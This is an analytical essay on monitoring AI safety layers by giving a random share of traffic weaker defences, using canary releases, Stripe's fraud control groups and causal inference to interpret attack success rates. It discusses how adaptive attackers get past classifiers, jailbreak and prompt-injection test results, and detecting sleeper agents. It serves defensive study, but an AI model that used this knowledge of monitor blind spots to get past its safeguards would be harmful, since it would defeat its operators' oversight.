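# Serving a small share of traffic with weaker defences to detect adaptive attackers

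## Where the method comes from: canary releases and fraud control groups

Companies that offer AI models to the public use several layers of protection to prevent harm. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a convincing email from a bank, in order to steal the reader's password. The model's training should lead it to refuse. If it doesn't, a classifier (a program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable) may block the request, another classifier may block the reply, and staff may close the account after a few such requests. Together, these layers form the defence stack. Real stacks can be more elaborate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the AI developer Anthropic on probes, which read a model's internal activity, on classifiers that judge a whole exchange, and on two-stage classifiers.

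An attack attempt is a request, or a linked series of requests, for a result the defences are meant to prevent. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. If a service faces 400 attempts to produce a bank email in a week and 12 yield a usable one, the rate is 3%. The rate depends heavily on who or what judges success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight attacks on three models that anyone can download. Attacks in languages with little training text succeeded 96.0% of the time when a keyword check judged them, and 2.7% when a language model judged them using a set of scoring instructions. Two success rates are comparable only if the same judge used the same rule for both.

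A would-be thief whose request fails in English may try another language, or ask for a "sample for staff training", and keep whatever works. An attacker who changes method in response to the defences is an adaptive attacker. The operator may not notice the change for some time. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a safety classifier whose accuracy has slipped from 95% to 80% produces no error signal. To find the drop, somebody has to check the classifier's decisions against the correct answers, and in live systems those checks tend to come days or weeks late.

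One way to notice sooner is to serve a small, randomly chosen share of accounts with one or more layers removed or loosened. Those accounts form the relaxed arm, and the accounts behind the full stack form the production arm. The operator tracks the attack success rate in each. Take some invented numbers, with the output classifier as the missing layer: 40% of attempts succeed in the relaxed arm and 2% in production. If the production rate climbs to 10% while the relaxed arm stays at 40%, attackers have probably learned to pass the output classifier. If the relaxed arm climbs to 70% while production stays near 2%, the attacks have grown stronger against every other layer, and the output classifier is still covering for them. An operator with only the production figure would see nothing at all in that second case. (Dividing the production rate by the relaxed rate gives the bypass ratio, which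 puts the comparison into one number.)

Both parts of this method came to chatbots from other fields. Software engineers have long sent a small share of live traffic to a different version of a system, and payment companies have deliberately let suspected fraud through to measure it.

### Canary releases in software

The term "canary release" comes from coal mining. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) traces it to the Scottish physiologist John Scott Haldane, who in 1913 proposed taking a caged canary into a mine to detect dangerous gas. A canary is smaller than a miner and breathes faster, so the gas overcomes the bird first.

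Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. The part of the service that gets the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. Engineers do this because a test environment never quite matches the live one, and some defects only show up under real traffic. In the chapter's example, a new version of a web application has a fault that makes 20% of requests fail. If the team first gives that version 5% of traffic instead of releasing it everywhere, the overall failure rate is 1% (20% of 5%) rather than 20%, and users hardly notice.

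The engineers may hardly notice the fault either, because an overall error rate of 1% can look like the usual background level. The fault becomes clear only when the team plots errors separately for each version. A relaxed arm's results are similarly hidden if anyone pools them with production results.

Google built a central service to judge canaries after exposure, and according to Davidovič and Beyer it evaluates hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. It compares the canary with the control on measures such as crash rate, using at least five minutes of data, and returns FAIL if the canary is meaningfully worse and PASS otherwise. It returns NONE if the infrastructure was down and it could not reach a verdict. By design, it gives no p-value or confidence score, because every tool that received one would need its own rule for acting on it. After a FAIL, the release typically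 pauses or rolls back.

The control has to run at the same time as the canary. Google warns against replacing the whole system and comparing the week before with the week after, because time is one of the biggest sources of change. For instance, people use a service differently at weekends. The case for a simultaneous control is, if anything, stronger with attackers. A new trick that spreads through a forum on a Saturday reaches both the canary and the control that day, whereas an operator comparing before and after would attribute its effect to whatever they changed on Friday.

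A relaxed arm uses the same traffic split and simultaneous control as a canary release, but the rest of the practice needs changing. A release canary is a candidate that the team hopes to keep, whereas the relaxed arm is deliberately worse. Testing whether it is meaningfully worse would return FAIL every day and provide no useful information. The operator wants to know how large the gap between the arms is and whether it changes.

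A release team knows exactly where and when the service changed, which Davidovič and Beyer count as an advantage over general monitoring. With a relaxed arm, the software ideally stays the same and the change comes from attackers, at an unknown time. This makes one of Davidovič and Beyer's warnings more serious here than for releases. Google's service learns what is normal from past evaluations, so a team that keeps retrying a dangerous release can eventually train it to accept the danger. An alarm that learned what is normal from the relaxed arm's own recent history could similarly come to accept a slow adaptation by attackers.

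A release canary also usually ends soon, while a relaxed arm may have to run for months to be useful. Google's engineers do allow a canary to run indefinitely if it is small enough for its failures to fit within the error budget, which is the amount of failure the service's availability target permits. An AI operator applying the same reasoning would have to say how many extra harmful answers a month are acceptable, which is much harder than saying how many failed page loads are.

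### Other things called canaries

In work on AI security the word "canary" usually means something different, and a reader who searches for it will mostly find the following.

A canary is often a planted token. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents, generates fresh random tokens for each request and places them in the model's context. If a token appears in the output, something has leaked, and the system rejects the input. The open-source tools Rebuff and Vigil plant "canary words" in a model's hidden instructions for a similar reason. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) reports that the default checks in both tools missed every prompt leak in its attacks, apparently because the model treated the marks around the word as a comment.

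In other work, a canary is a question with a known answer. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses canaries to look for models with hidden bad behaviour. The method inserts two simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, into each prompt from a pool of ten. It flags a reply that differs too much from answers the model gave in a safe state.

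Leong uses "canary" for a second classifier. The attacker has tuned an input to fool only the first classifier, so a disagreement between the two scores reveals the attack. For one pair of classifiers, this caught 37 of 49 inputs that had fooled the first. It caught only 1 of 50 in a test where both classifiers already judged the content harmful, because their scores then differed little.

All of these check individual requests or replies, and every user has the same defences. A relaxed arm weakens the defences for some users and compares what happens to attacks in aggregate. Leong's second classifier comes closest because it also compares two readings, but those readings are scores, which an operator can collect without letting anything through.

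### What Stripe learned from payments it would have blocked

The closest well-documented analogue of the relaxed arm comes from card payments. Stripe processes payments for online businesses and gives every payment a fraud-risk score. In a conference talk published in May 2018, Michael Manapat, who managed a product group there, explained how the company evaluates its scoring model (*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*).

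Stripe learns that a payment was fraudulent when the real cardholder disputes the charge, which can take a week or a couple of months. If Stripe blocks the payment, there is no charge to dispute, so Stripe doesn't find out whether it stopped a thief or turned away an honest customer. As its system gets better at blocking fraud, Stripe therefore learns less about fraud.

Counting every blocked case as fraud mislabels the honest ones. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) tested the effect in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, using more than 500,000 applications for accounts at a large bank. Each month they trained new models on data that labelled as fraud every application that earlier models had flagged, and they set each model to flag 5% of the applicants labelled honest in that data. The models actually flagged a much higher share of honest applicants, and the gap widened as the wrong labels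 accumulated. A bank relying on those labels would not have seen the gap, because its own data would still have shown 5%.

An AI service has the same blind spot. If the input classifier blocks a request, the model never answers it, so the operator cannot tell whether the answer would have been dangerous, useless or a refusal.

Stripe's remedy was to let a few of the condemned payments go ahead. In Manapat's simplest version, Stripe blocks payments that score above 50, except that each one has a 5% chance of going through anyway. He worked an example with figures that he himself called fake:

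| Risk score | Payments | Outcome known | Legitimate | Fraudulent | Estimated fraud in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 890,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Of the 5,000 high-scoring payments that went through, 4,000 turned out to be fraud, so the model's precision (the share of its blocks that are correct) is about 80%. Only one in twenty high-scoring payments went through, so the whole high-scoring group contains about 4,000 × 20 = 80,000 frauds. The model missed another 10,000 frauds, which scored below 50. Its recall (the share of all fraud that it catches) is therefore about 80,000 / 90,000, or 0.89. Without the 5% release, Stripe would know about the 10,000 misses but not what share of all fraud they made up.

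By the same figures, 10,000 frauds get through when every high-scoring payment is blocked, and the release that provides this knowledge raises the number to 14,000. The experiment therefore increases fraud by 40%, although it affects only half of one percent of all payments.

### Spending the losses where they teach most

Manapat thought the flat 5% rate was wasteful. A payment that scores 100 is very probably fraud, so letting it through costs money and mostly confirms what the model predicted, whereas a payment that scores 51 could easily be honest. He therefore proposed a release chance that falls as the score rises, from fairly high just above the threshold to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at the very top. He gave the hypothetical example of a risk team that allows $10,000 a month of intentional fraud for evaluation. With a fixed budget like this, the team ought to accept losses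 on the payments the model is least sure about.

Once the chance of release varies, multiplying everything by twenty no longer works. Each payment needs its own weight, equal to one divided by its chance of release. A fraud that had a 0.01 chance of going through stands for 100 similar frauds, 99 of which Stripe presumably blocked. Writing pᵢ for the release chance of payment i, the estimate is

total fraud ≈ Σ 1/pᵢ, summed over the fraudulent payments that went through.

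On average, the weighted total equals the true number of frauds, because each fraud adds 1/pᵢ with probability pᵢ and nothing otherwise, for an expected contribution of one. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. It only works if Stripe records the release probability at the moment of decision, along with the score, the action the model recommended and the action taken.

Manapat illustrated it with a handful of payments, of which four went through:

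| Score | Chance of release | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | legitimate |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | fraud |
| between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | legitimate |
| 65 | 0.2 | 5 | fraud |

Payments above 50 carry a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so the precision of the existing rule is 5/9, or 0.56. Fraud has a total weight of 6, of which 5 lies above 50, so recall is 0.83. Stripe can also use the same four rows to evaluate a rule it never applied. If it had blocked only payments above 62, all the blocked weight would have been fraud and recall would still have been 0.83. Four payments are too few to support a conclusion, but with millions of rows a company can test any number of rules and models on one set of records.

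Manapat acknowledged that Stripe's first estimates of precision and recall, computed over a rolling 90-day window, fluctuated widely because the release curve was steep. A single released payment that had a one-in-10,000 chance of release carries a weight of 10,000, so the estimate jumps when that payment enters the window and again when it leaves. Anyone monitoring the estimate for signs of new attacks will mistake these jumps for attacks.

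The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, but a fraudster's ten attempts in a row with the same card are not. Manapat dealt with this by making one random draw per checkout session and using it to allow or block every attempt in that session. People who attack chatbots retry at least as persistently, so I expect the same point to apply fully there.

### When "the attackers adapted" is the wrong explanation

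The most relevant part of the talk is Manapat's story about a misdiagnosis, which he told with illustrative dates. At the end of 2013, the company trains a fraud model, sees good results on its validation data (data kept aside to test the model), and starts blocking payments. A year later, it trains a new model with the same features and algorithm on a fresh year of payments. The validation results are much worse, and poor performance in production confirms them.

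He said a common explanation is that fraudsters had adapted. He agreed that they do change their behaviour, but he did not think this could account for so large a drop. The main cause was the company's own blocking. The first model was trained on payments that no model had filtered, while its successor was trained only on those the first one let through. Most of the obvious fraud was therefore missing from the second model's training data, and the fraud that remained was presumably the kind that looked most like legitimate payments.

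An AI operator could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it tightens a classifier in March, and by April the attacks that still succeed look unfamiliar and a detector trained on them performs badly. Clever new attackers may have arrived, or these may be the old attackers who remain after the March classifier stopped the others. Production data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but data from a randomly chosen group not subject to the new classifier might, because the old attacks would still succeed there if anyone is still sending them.

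### Control groups and the case for random selection

Stripe's approach was common. Tax, de Vries and colleagues, who worked at the travel site Booking.com, wrote in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) that many e-commerce applications deal with missing outcomes by keeping a control group, a certain percentage of transactions that the company always approves. They were describing general practice and gave no percentage for Booking.com itself. A control group supplies an unbiased sample of outcomes, but they call it very costly because the company must purposely let a share of fraud through.

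They also observed that a company learns more from approving a payment than from blocking it. When it approves a payment, it sees what happened and can work out what a block would have achieved, but when it blocks one, it doesn't see what would have happened if it had approved it. They also described a complication with layered defences. Updating a fraud check at login changes which fraudsters reach the check at payment, so the later check's figures shift even though nobody has changed it.

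*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) examines whether insurers can skip random selection and study only their most suspicious claims. Visibility is reversed in insurance, because an insurer learns the truth about a claim only if it investigates. Insurers typically investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. The paper's alternative picks claims at random, with probability proportional to that prediction, so a suspicious claim is likely to be picked and an innocent-looking one still might be.

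In the main simulation, each claim had two characteristics, both between 0 and 1, and the model had to learn how much each contributed to the likelihood of fraud. The true weights were 1 and 1. The simulation ran each strategy 50 times, with 1,000 investigations per run. The usual strategy always picked claims with both characteristics at their maximum. Investigating such claims gives information only about the sum of the two weights. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit the results as well as 1 and 1, however many claims are investigated, so the estimates settled on wrong values. The randomised strategy chose a variety of claims and found the true weights.

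This evidence comes from a small artificial world, and the authors offer their general condition for successful learning as a conjecture. They also note that a test on real data would be difficult because it would need a set of claims that somebody had once investigated at random. Still, the mechanism is simple and not specific to insurance. A selection rule that never samples cases from some region provides no data to correct a mistaken estimate for that region. Inverse-probability weighting also requires every case to have some chance of release, because a case with no chance would need a weight of one divided by zero.

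Fraud control groups differ from a relaxed arm in who is included and, more importantly, in the possible losses. Stripe kept scoring every payment and randomised only those it was about to block, so ordinary customers were never part of the experiment. An operator who assigns whole accounts to weaker defences includes all users, although the missing layer would never have done anything for most of them. A fraudulent payment costs a known amount, which the company can cap, budget for and repay. Some harmful answers from an AI model are trivial, but others do harm that no budget can cover.

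### Holdouts on social media

Meta's *Integrity holdouts* explains that the company exempts a small subset of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to provide a baseline for measuring what enforcement achieves. The exemption lasts at most seven days, after which Meta enforces as usual, and it never covers severe violations such as imagery of child exploitation. This policy is current, and Meta updated the page on 9 March 2026. Excluding severe violations seems plainly right, but it means the holdout can't measure how well enforcement works on the worst content.

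An earlier study at the same company came closer to a relaxed arm, because it weakened protections for users rather than posts. TIME's *Why Some People See More Disturbing Content on Facebook Than Others* (2021), drawing on documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, reported that in 2019 Facebook removed "demotions" for a test group of roughly 2% of users. Demotions reduce the spread of posts that probably break the rules or come close. According to the internal report, 11% of users saw content marked as disturbing every day, 39% saw content that could count as hateful, and 32% saw borderline nudity. A company spokesperson replied that the numbers reflected only the rollback's effect on the test group, and that such testing was standard in the industry.

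The effect is hard to judge from the article, which gives no comparable percentages for users whose protections stayed on. The internal report itself advised caution about the exact values, since it counted a single view of a single post as a bad experience. The episode does show that a large platform has withdrawn safety measures from some of its users for measurement, and that the public learned of it through a leak.

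### What AI developers have published

A search of research preprints from 2025 onward and a general web search found no AI developer that reports serving a share of live traffic with weaker defences to observe attackers. This does not show that no developer does it. Only two searches were run, and a company would have good reasons to keep the practice quiet, one being that attackers would look for the less protected traffic.

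Developers do publish related work. Cunningham and colleagues credit a team member with monitoring classifiers in real-world traffic and thank outside testers who attacked the system on request. Such monitoring can supply the production side of the comparison. Hired testers show what skilled people can do when asked, which may differ from what real attackers are currently doing.

OpenAI has described another approach on its alignment blog. OpenAI takes a representative sample from WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose participants got free use of earlier ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their transcripts. A newer model writes a new final reply to each conversation, and OpenAI checks how well the results predict that model's behaviour in its own recent traffic. Nobody receives the new replies, so no user is put at risk. But the people in those transcripts were writing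 to an older model, so they chose any tricks they used before the newer model's defences existed.

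## What the difference between the two arms measures

In the earlier invented example, the relaxed arm lacks only the output classifier. If the operator receives 1,000 attack attempts a day and assigns 1% of accounts to that arm, then on an average day the relaxed arm receives 10 attempts, of which 4 succeed, and production receives 990, of which about 20 succeed.

Write s_R for the attack success rate in the relaxed arm and s_P for the rate in production. Here s_R = 0.40 and s_P = 0.02, so the bypass ratio is

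b = s_P / s_R = 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05.

A ratio of 1 would mean that the output classifier makes no difference, and a ratio of 0 would mean that nothing gets past it. A ratio of 0.05 suggests that 5 of every 100 attacks that can defeat the other layers can also defeat the output classifier. This is the most useful way to read b, but it depends on assumptions that the operator has to check.

### Why the ratio counts the attacks that pass the layer

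Suppose the operator could send every attempt through both stacks and compare the results. Each attempt would fall into one of four groups. Epidemiologists sort patients in the same way. *Vaccine Effects on In-hospital COVID-19 Outcomes* calls people "doomed" if they would end up in hospital with or without the vaccine, "protected" if the vaccine would keep them out, "harmed" if they would end up there only when vaccinated, and "immune" if they would stay out either way. With the output classifier in place of the vaccine, and a successful attack in place of a hospital stay, the invented example looks like this:

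| Group | Without the classifier | With the classifier | Attempts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | attack succeeds | attack succeeds | 20 |
| Protected | attack succeeds | attack fails | 380 |
| Harmed | attack fails | attack succeeds | 0 |
| Immune | attack fails | attack fails | 600 |

Successes in the relaxed arm come from the doomed and protected groups, which make up 400 attempts in 1,000, while successes in production come from the doomed and harmed groups. If the harmed group is empty, the 20 successes in production are the part of those 400 that the classifier fails to stop. In that case, 20/400 of the attacks that work without the classifier also work with it.

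The operator never sees both outcomes for the same attempt. It only sees two rates, from two sets of accounts, and random assignment is what allows each set to stand in for the other. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what such rates can establish. They define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome which did occur would not have occurred without its suspected cause. Take the missing classifier as the cause and a successful attack as the outcome. Their formula is then

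probability of necessity = 1 − 1/(s_R / s_P) = 1 − b = 0.95.

So 95% of the successful attacks in the relaxed arm would have failed with the classifier on. The formula requires two conditions. First, nothing else may influence both which arm an attack lands in and whether it succeeds. Random assignment ensures this at the start. Second, removing the classifier must never turn a success into a failure, meaning the harmed group must be empty.

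If the harmed group may contain attacks, Tian and Pearl show that 0.95 is only a lower limit. In the invented example the upper limit is 1, because all 20 of production's successes could be attacks that work only when the classifier is present. The share of attacks that work with or without the classifier is then at most the ratio b, so here it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.05.

### Attacks that succeed because a layer is there

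An output classifier that can only release or block a reply cannot produce a harmed attack from a single request, because blocking a reply never makes a failed attack succeed. Some layers can also send a request to a different model. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 discusses classifiers that pass some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Opus 5 with this fallback behaved slightly worse on some measures than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 scored worse on them. Anthropic still believed the whole system was safer, since the older model is less capable. But a request that Opus 5 would have refused could conceivably reach Opus 4.8 and succeed, so an operator who tests such a layer should treat b as an upper limit.

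Retries can have a similar effect when an attempt is counted as a whole series of requests. In the relaxed arm, an attacker may accept a mediocre first answer and stop. In production, the classifier blocks that answer, so the attacker rewrites the request and may end up with a better answer.

### Whether the same attacks reach both arms

Vaccine trials have this problem too. *Study Designs for Evaluating Different Efficacy and Effectiveness Aspects of Vaccines* (Halloran, Struchiner and Longini, 1997) defines vaccine efficacy as 1 minus the relative risk, which is the infection rate among vaccinated people divided by the rate among unvaccinated people. In its example from the early twentieth century, Greenwood and Yule counted 56 cases of typhoid among 10,378 vaccinated soldiers and 272 among 8,936 unvaccinated ones, which gives a relative risk of 0.18 and an efficacy of 0.82. The bypass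 ratio is the same kind of relative risk, so the output classifier in the invented example has an efficacy of 0.95.

Halloran and colleagues split an infection rate into three factors: how many contacts people make, how likely a contact with an infectious person is to transmit the disease, and how common infection is among the people they meet. If the first and last factors are the same for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, they cancel in the ratio of the two groups' rates, leaving only the vaccine's effect on transmission. An epidemic that doubles everyone's exposure would therefore barely change the estimated efficacy. The bypass ratio likewise stays about the same when attacks get better at defeating the layers both arms share, provided the output classifier still stops the same proportion of them.

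Halloran and colleagues caution that the cancellation is rarely so simple, because the groups differ in other ways. In a 1930s study of a whooping cough vaccine, efficacy was 0.85 when the researchers counted all cases per year of observation, but 0.61 among children exposed to the disease at home. An operator could similarly get one ratio from all attackers and a worse one from only the persistent attackers.

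*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on random assignment with real attackers. It describes an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. In the experiment, 15,448 users submitted 279,675 prompts. The game randomly assigned each player a language model and a type of task, and randomised the order of three levels with different defences. But players reached those levels only after beating an easier level, and one of the models made that level slightly harder. The players who got through were therefore a selected group, and how strongly they were selected probably depended on their model. The final level combined all three defences, and between 2.9% and 6.4% of those who played it won, depending on the task. These players had already beaten each defence separately, so a random group of players would probably have done worse.

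Account bans could undo random assignment in much the same way. Suppose staff close accounts after several blocked replies. Clumsy attackers in production would trigger the output classifier and soon lose their accounts, while those in the relaxed arm would trigger nothing and stay. After a month, production would contain a higher proportion of skilled attackers, and b would rise even if nobody had learned anything.

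In the same study, Pfister and colleagues also measured the overlap between defences more directly. They resubmitted the last prompts from each session to all three defences and compared the outcomes for each prompt. Only 14.5% of these attacks were blocked by all three, so the defences mostly stopped different attacks. However, this test doesn't account for adaptation, because a player might have changed a prompt after a defence refused it.

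### Ratios from laboratory tests

AI developers publish attack success rates with and without safeguards, which suggest what values the bypass ratio b can take. The rates come from laboratory tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material such as a web page to hijack a model that reads it. Anthropic tested its Opus 4.5 model in a browser against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The older safeguards had a bypass ratio of 0.95, so they added almost nothing to the model's own resistance, while the improved ones had a ratio of about 0.18. For a later model, Opus 4.8, VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives rates of 31.5% without safeguards and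 0.5% with them, a ratio of 0.016.

An adaptive attacker may tune its attacks separately to each setup. If so, the two success rates come from different attacks, and their ratio measures how much the safeguards reduce the attacker's success rather than how many attacks succeed against both setups. With a live relaxed arm, the two rates come closer to reflecting the same attacks, as long as attackers can't tell which arm they are in.

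The ratio also depends heavily on what counts as one attempt. VentureBeat reports a test of Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface, in which the attacker had up to 200 tries. By the last try, the attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a ratio of 0.73. Repetition alone can push a ratio towards 1. In the invented example, suppose each attacker sends 50 requests and each request succeeds independently at the usual rate for its arm. Nearly every attacker in the relaxed arm would succeed at least once, as would 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of those in production. The ratio would be 0.05 per request but about 0.64 per attacker, although the classifier and attacks are the same. The operator can use either definition, but switching from the first to the second would make the defence appear to have collapsed.

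### How to read a change

Rearranging the definition of b gives s_P = b × s_R. The production rate (s_P) is the strength of attacks against the shared layers (s_R) multiplied by the proportion that get past the layer under test (b). The table shows what happens when one or both of these factors change. Its numbers, like the starting values, are invented.

| Pattern | s_R | s_P | b | Most likely reading |
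|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 | |
| Production rises alone | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Attackers have learned to pass the output classifier |
| Both rise by the same factor | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Attacks are stronger against the layers both arms share, or the mix of attacks has changed |
| Relaxed rises alone | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Attacks are stronger, and the output classifier still holds |
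| Relaxed falls alone | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | Attackers have specialised against the output classifier, or have noticed the relaxed arm |

The success rate can rise in production alone, which is the pattern most operators will be looking for, without any attacker having learned anything. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 daily attempts come from people who know a trick for passing the classifier, and 11 of those succeed. The other 900 come from amateurs, and 9 of those succeed. Both groups succeed 40% of the time in the relaxed arm. If half the amateurs then lose interest, production's success rate rises from 2% to 2.8%, the relaxed rate stays at 40%, and b rises from 0.05 to 0.07, even though the number of successful attacks per day falls from 20 to about 16. The operator should therefore keep the counts of attempts and successes next to the rates.

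The operator's own changes can also produce these patterns. If a software fault switches off the output classifier, s_P will jump towards 0.40 and b towards 1. A new model affects both arms. The success rate of Anthropic's browser attacks, measured without safeguards and with extended thinking (the model reasons at length before it acts), fell from 31.5% against Opus 4.8 to 3.70% against Opus 5. An operator who saw a drop like this in a relaxed arm and forgot about the model change might conclude that attackers had become much less skilled.

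A large improvement of this kind also makes the ratio less informative. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5's browser agents in 129 test scenarios, presumably with safeguards on. The bypass ratio is then zero whether the safeguards are excellent or only good enough for those 129 scenarios.

When the relaxed rate rises alone, the extra successes must all be attacks that the output classifier stops. If the classifier had kept letting through 5% of them, the production rate would have risen to 0.035, and both arms would have risen together. Users in production are no worse off for now, but the operator depends on the classifier more than before. If the classifier failed for a day, about 700 attacks would succeed, instead of the 400 that would have succeeded before the rise.

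### Do attacks lose strength when they are tuned to pass a defence?

The last row of the table is based on the assumption that specialising an attack to evade the classifier makes it worse at getting a useful answer out of the model. If that is generally true, a falling relaxed rate could be an early sign of adaptation.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that jailbreaking can make a model's answers less accurate. The researchers made models refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and then used eight kinds of attack to overcome the refusals. Some attacks left accuracy almost intact, while others reduced it by up to 92%, although they were about equally good at getting an answer. An operator who counts every answer as a success would see little difference between these attacks.

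Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 attacks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of mostly biological multiple-choice questions. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when its thinking time was unlimited. The strongest attack got past Anthropic's classifiers 92–100% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. Zhu and colleagues also found that versions of this attack that were better at evading the classifier did no more damage to the model's answers than versions that were worse at it.

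These results make specialisation a weaker explanation for a falling relaxed rate, at least where attackers are skilled and the model is recent. It remains plausible for less capable attackers, who may still lose accuracy when they evade the classifier. Some elaborate attacks in the same study evaded it 52–92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Specialisation also remains plausible for tasks that require the model to act in several steps. In a preliminary test on one such task, a subset of the attacks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also a poor guide to whether the model would refuse a harmful request. An operator who sees only the relaxed rate fall should probably first check whether attackers have found the arm and are avoiding it, or are moving their better attempts elsewhere.

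### What production could show without the relaxed arm

If graders can recognise successful attacks in production, an operator who only wants to know whether more attacks are succeeding can watch s_P without weakening anyone's defences. A rise from 2% to 10% will be visible there without the relaxed arm. Production also has 99 times as many attempts, so it will usually show a given proportional rise sooner.

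The relaxed arm helps to explain the rise. If s_P doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, b may have doubled to 0.10 while s_R stayed at 0.40, in which case the operator should work on the output classifier. Or s_R may have doubled to 0.80 while b stayed at 0.05, in which case the operator should work on the model's training or the input classifier. Production's success rate alone can't distinguish the two cases because, as with the payments that Stripe blocked, it doesn't show how the stopped attacks would have ended.

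Tax and colleagues list a related open problem in fraud detection, which is how to tell a change in attacks from a change in the company's own platform. They note that platform changes tend to be sudden, while fraudsters usually shift gradually, doing more of what works and occasionally retrying old methods. A relaxed arm solves part of this problem, because a change confined to one layer will move b and a change to the shared layers usually won't. But a weaker new model and stronger new attacks would both raise the two rates together, so the operator needs a record of its own releases to tell them apart.

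The other benefit is an early warning when s_R rises and s_P does not, although with about ten attempts a day the relaxed arm will need more than one day to show this. With an output classifier, the operator may be able to get the same warning more easily by grading the replies that the classifier blocks, since the model has already written them and they don't have to be sent to anyone.

Neither arm can reveal attacks that no grader recognises. Suppose 50 extra attempts a day use a new disguise, succeed with or without the classifier, and look like ordinary requests to the graders. The graders count them as neither attempts nor successes, so the recorded rates stay at 0.40 and 0.02, and their ratio at 0.05. Counting them would give 450 successes in 1,050 attempts without the classifier and 70 with it, so the true ratio is about 0.16. Sending more traffic to the relaxed arm would not bring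 the recorded ratio closer to the true one.

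## Deciding whether anyone should be served with weaker defences

Serving some traffic with weaker defences gives some attackers answers that the full defences would have withheld. Before accepting that, an operator should find out how much it can learn about the two success rates by other means. The table lists six options, roughly in order of how much output produced under weaker defences reaches people outside the company.

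| Option | What outsiders receive | What it can show about the two rates |
|---|---|---|
| Logging every layer's verdict | Nothing new | Changes in what each layer flags, but neither success rate |
| Hidden replay | Nothing new | Every pattern of change, for attacks that succeed or fail in one reply |
| Decoy answers | A harmless imitation of success | What detected attackers do when they think they have won |
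| Red team or bounty | Weaker output, for people under contract | Both rates, but for hired attackers |
| Vetted customers | Weaker output, for approved accounts | What the model produces without the layer, but no comparable rate |
| Randomly chosen users | Weaker output, for anyone | Every pattern, including attacks over many turns |

### Recording what every layer would have decided

In many stacks, processing stops once a layer blocks a request. If the input classifier rejects the request for a bank email, the later layers never run, and the log holds only one verdict. The operator could instead run further classifiers on the request and record their verdicts, while still acting only on the verdict it normally uses. This takes some computing and storage, and every user gets the same service as before.

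A shadow deployment classifies live traffic without affecting it. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the one at the technology company Cisco. Cisco's platform can run many versions of its guardrails (the software that detects and blocks attacks) at once, and typically runs a production version alongside a shadow version. Nobody can alter a version after release, so its behaviour stays the same. A new version first classifies stored prompts, then runs in shadow mode, and then customers move to it a few at a time. Before each move, the team compares the two versions' false alarms, missed attacks and overall flag rates. When the team can't use customers' prompts, it uses synthetic or previously captured ones.

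Anthropic has done something similar with a shadow deployment on production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the new classifiers flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the previous generation.

Both companies used shadow versions to check that a new defence wouldn't block too many honest users, and neither gives attack success rates from them. An operator could just as easily run a weaker version in shadow, such as an old classifier or the current stack minus a layer.

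An alarm based only on the classifiers' verdicts is easy to run but hard to interpret. Suppose a shadow classifier flags 30 requests a day that the live one passes, and two months later it flags 120. Attackers may have found wording that gets past the live classifier but not the shadow one, or a new group of honest users, such as nurses asking about overdoses, may have arrived whose requests the shadow classifier wrongly flags. Somebody has to look at the answers to tell which happened.

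### Hidden replay

The argument for serving real users with weaker defences comes from payments and applies poorly to language models. Stripe can find out how a blocked payment would have ended only by letting it through, but the operator of a language model can generate an answer without sending it to anyone. The operator can have the model write the bank email on an internal server, ask a grader whether a thief could use it, and then delete it.

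How the operator does this depends on the layer:

- An output classifier blocks a reply that the model has already written, so the operator only has to grade it.
- An input classifier blocks the request first, so the operator has to pass the request to the model internally and grade what comes back.
- Nobody can switch off refusal training for one request. The operator needs a second model, trained to answer everything, and has to guard it well.
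- Account bans are out of reach, because a banned attacker has stopped sending requests to replay.
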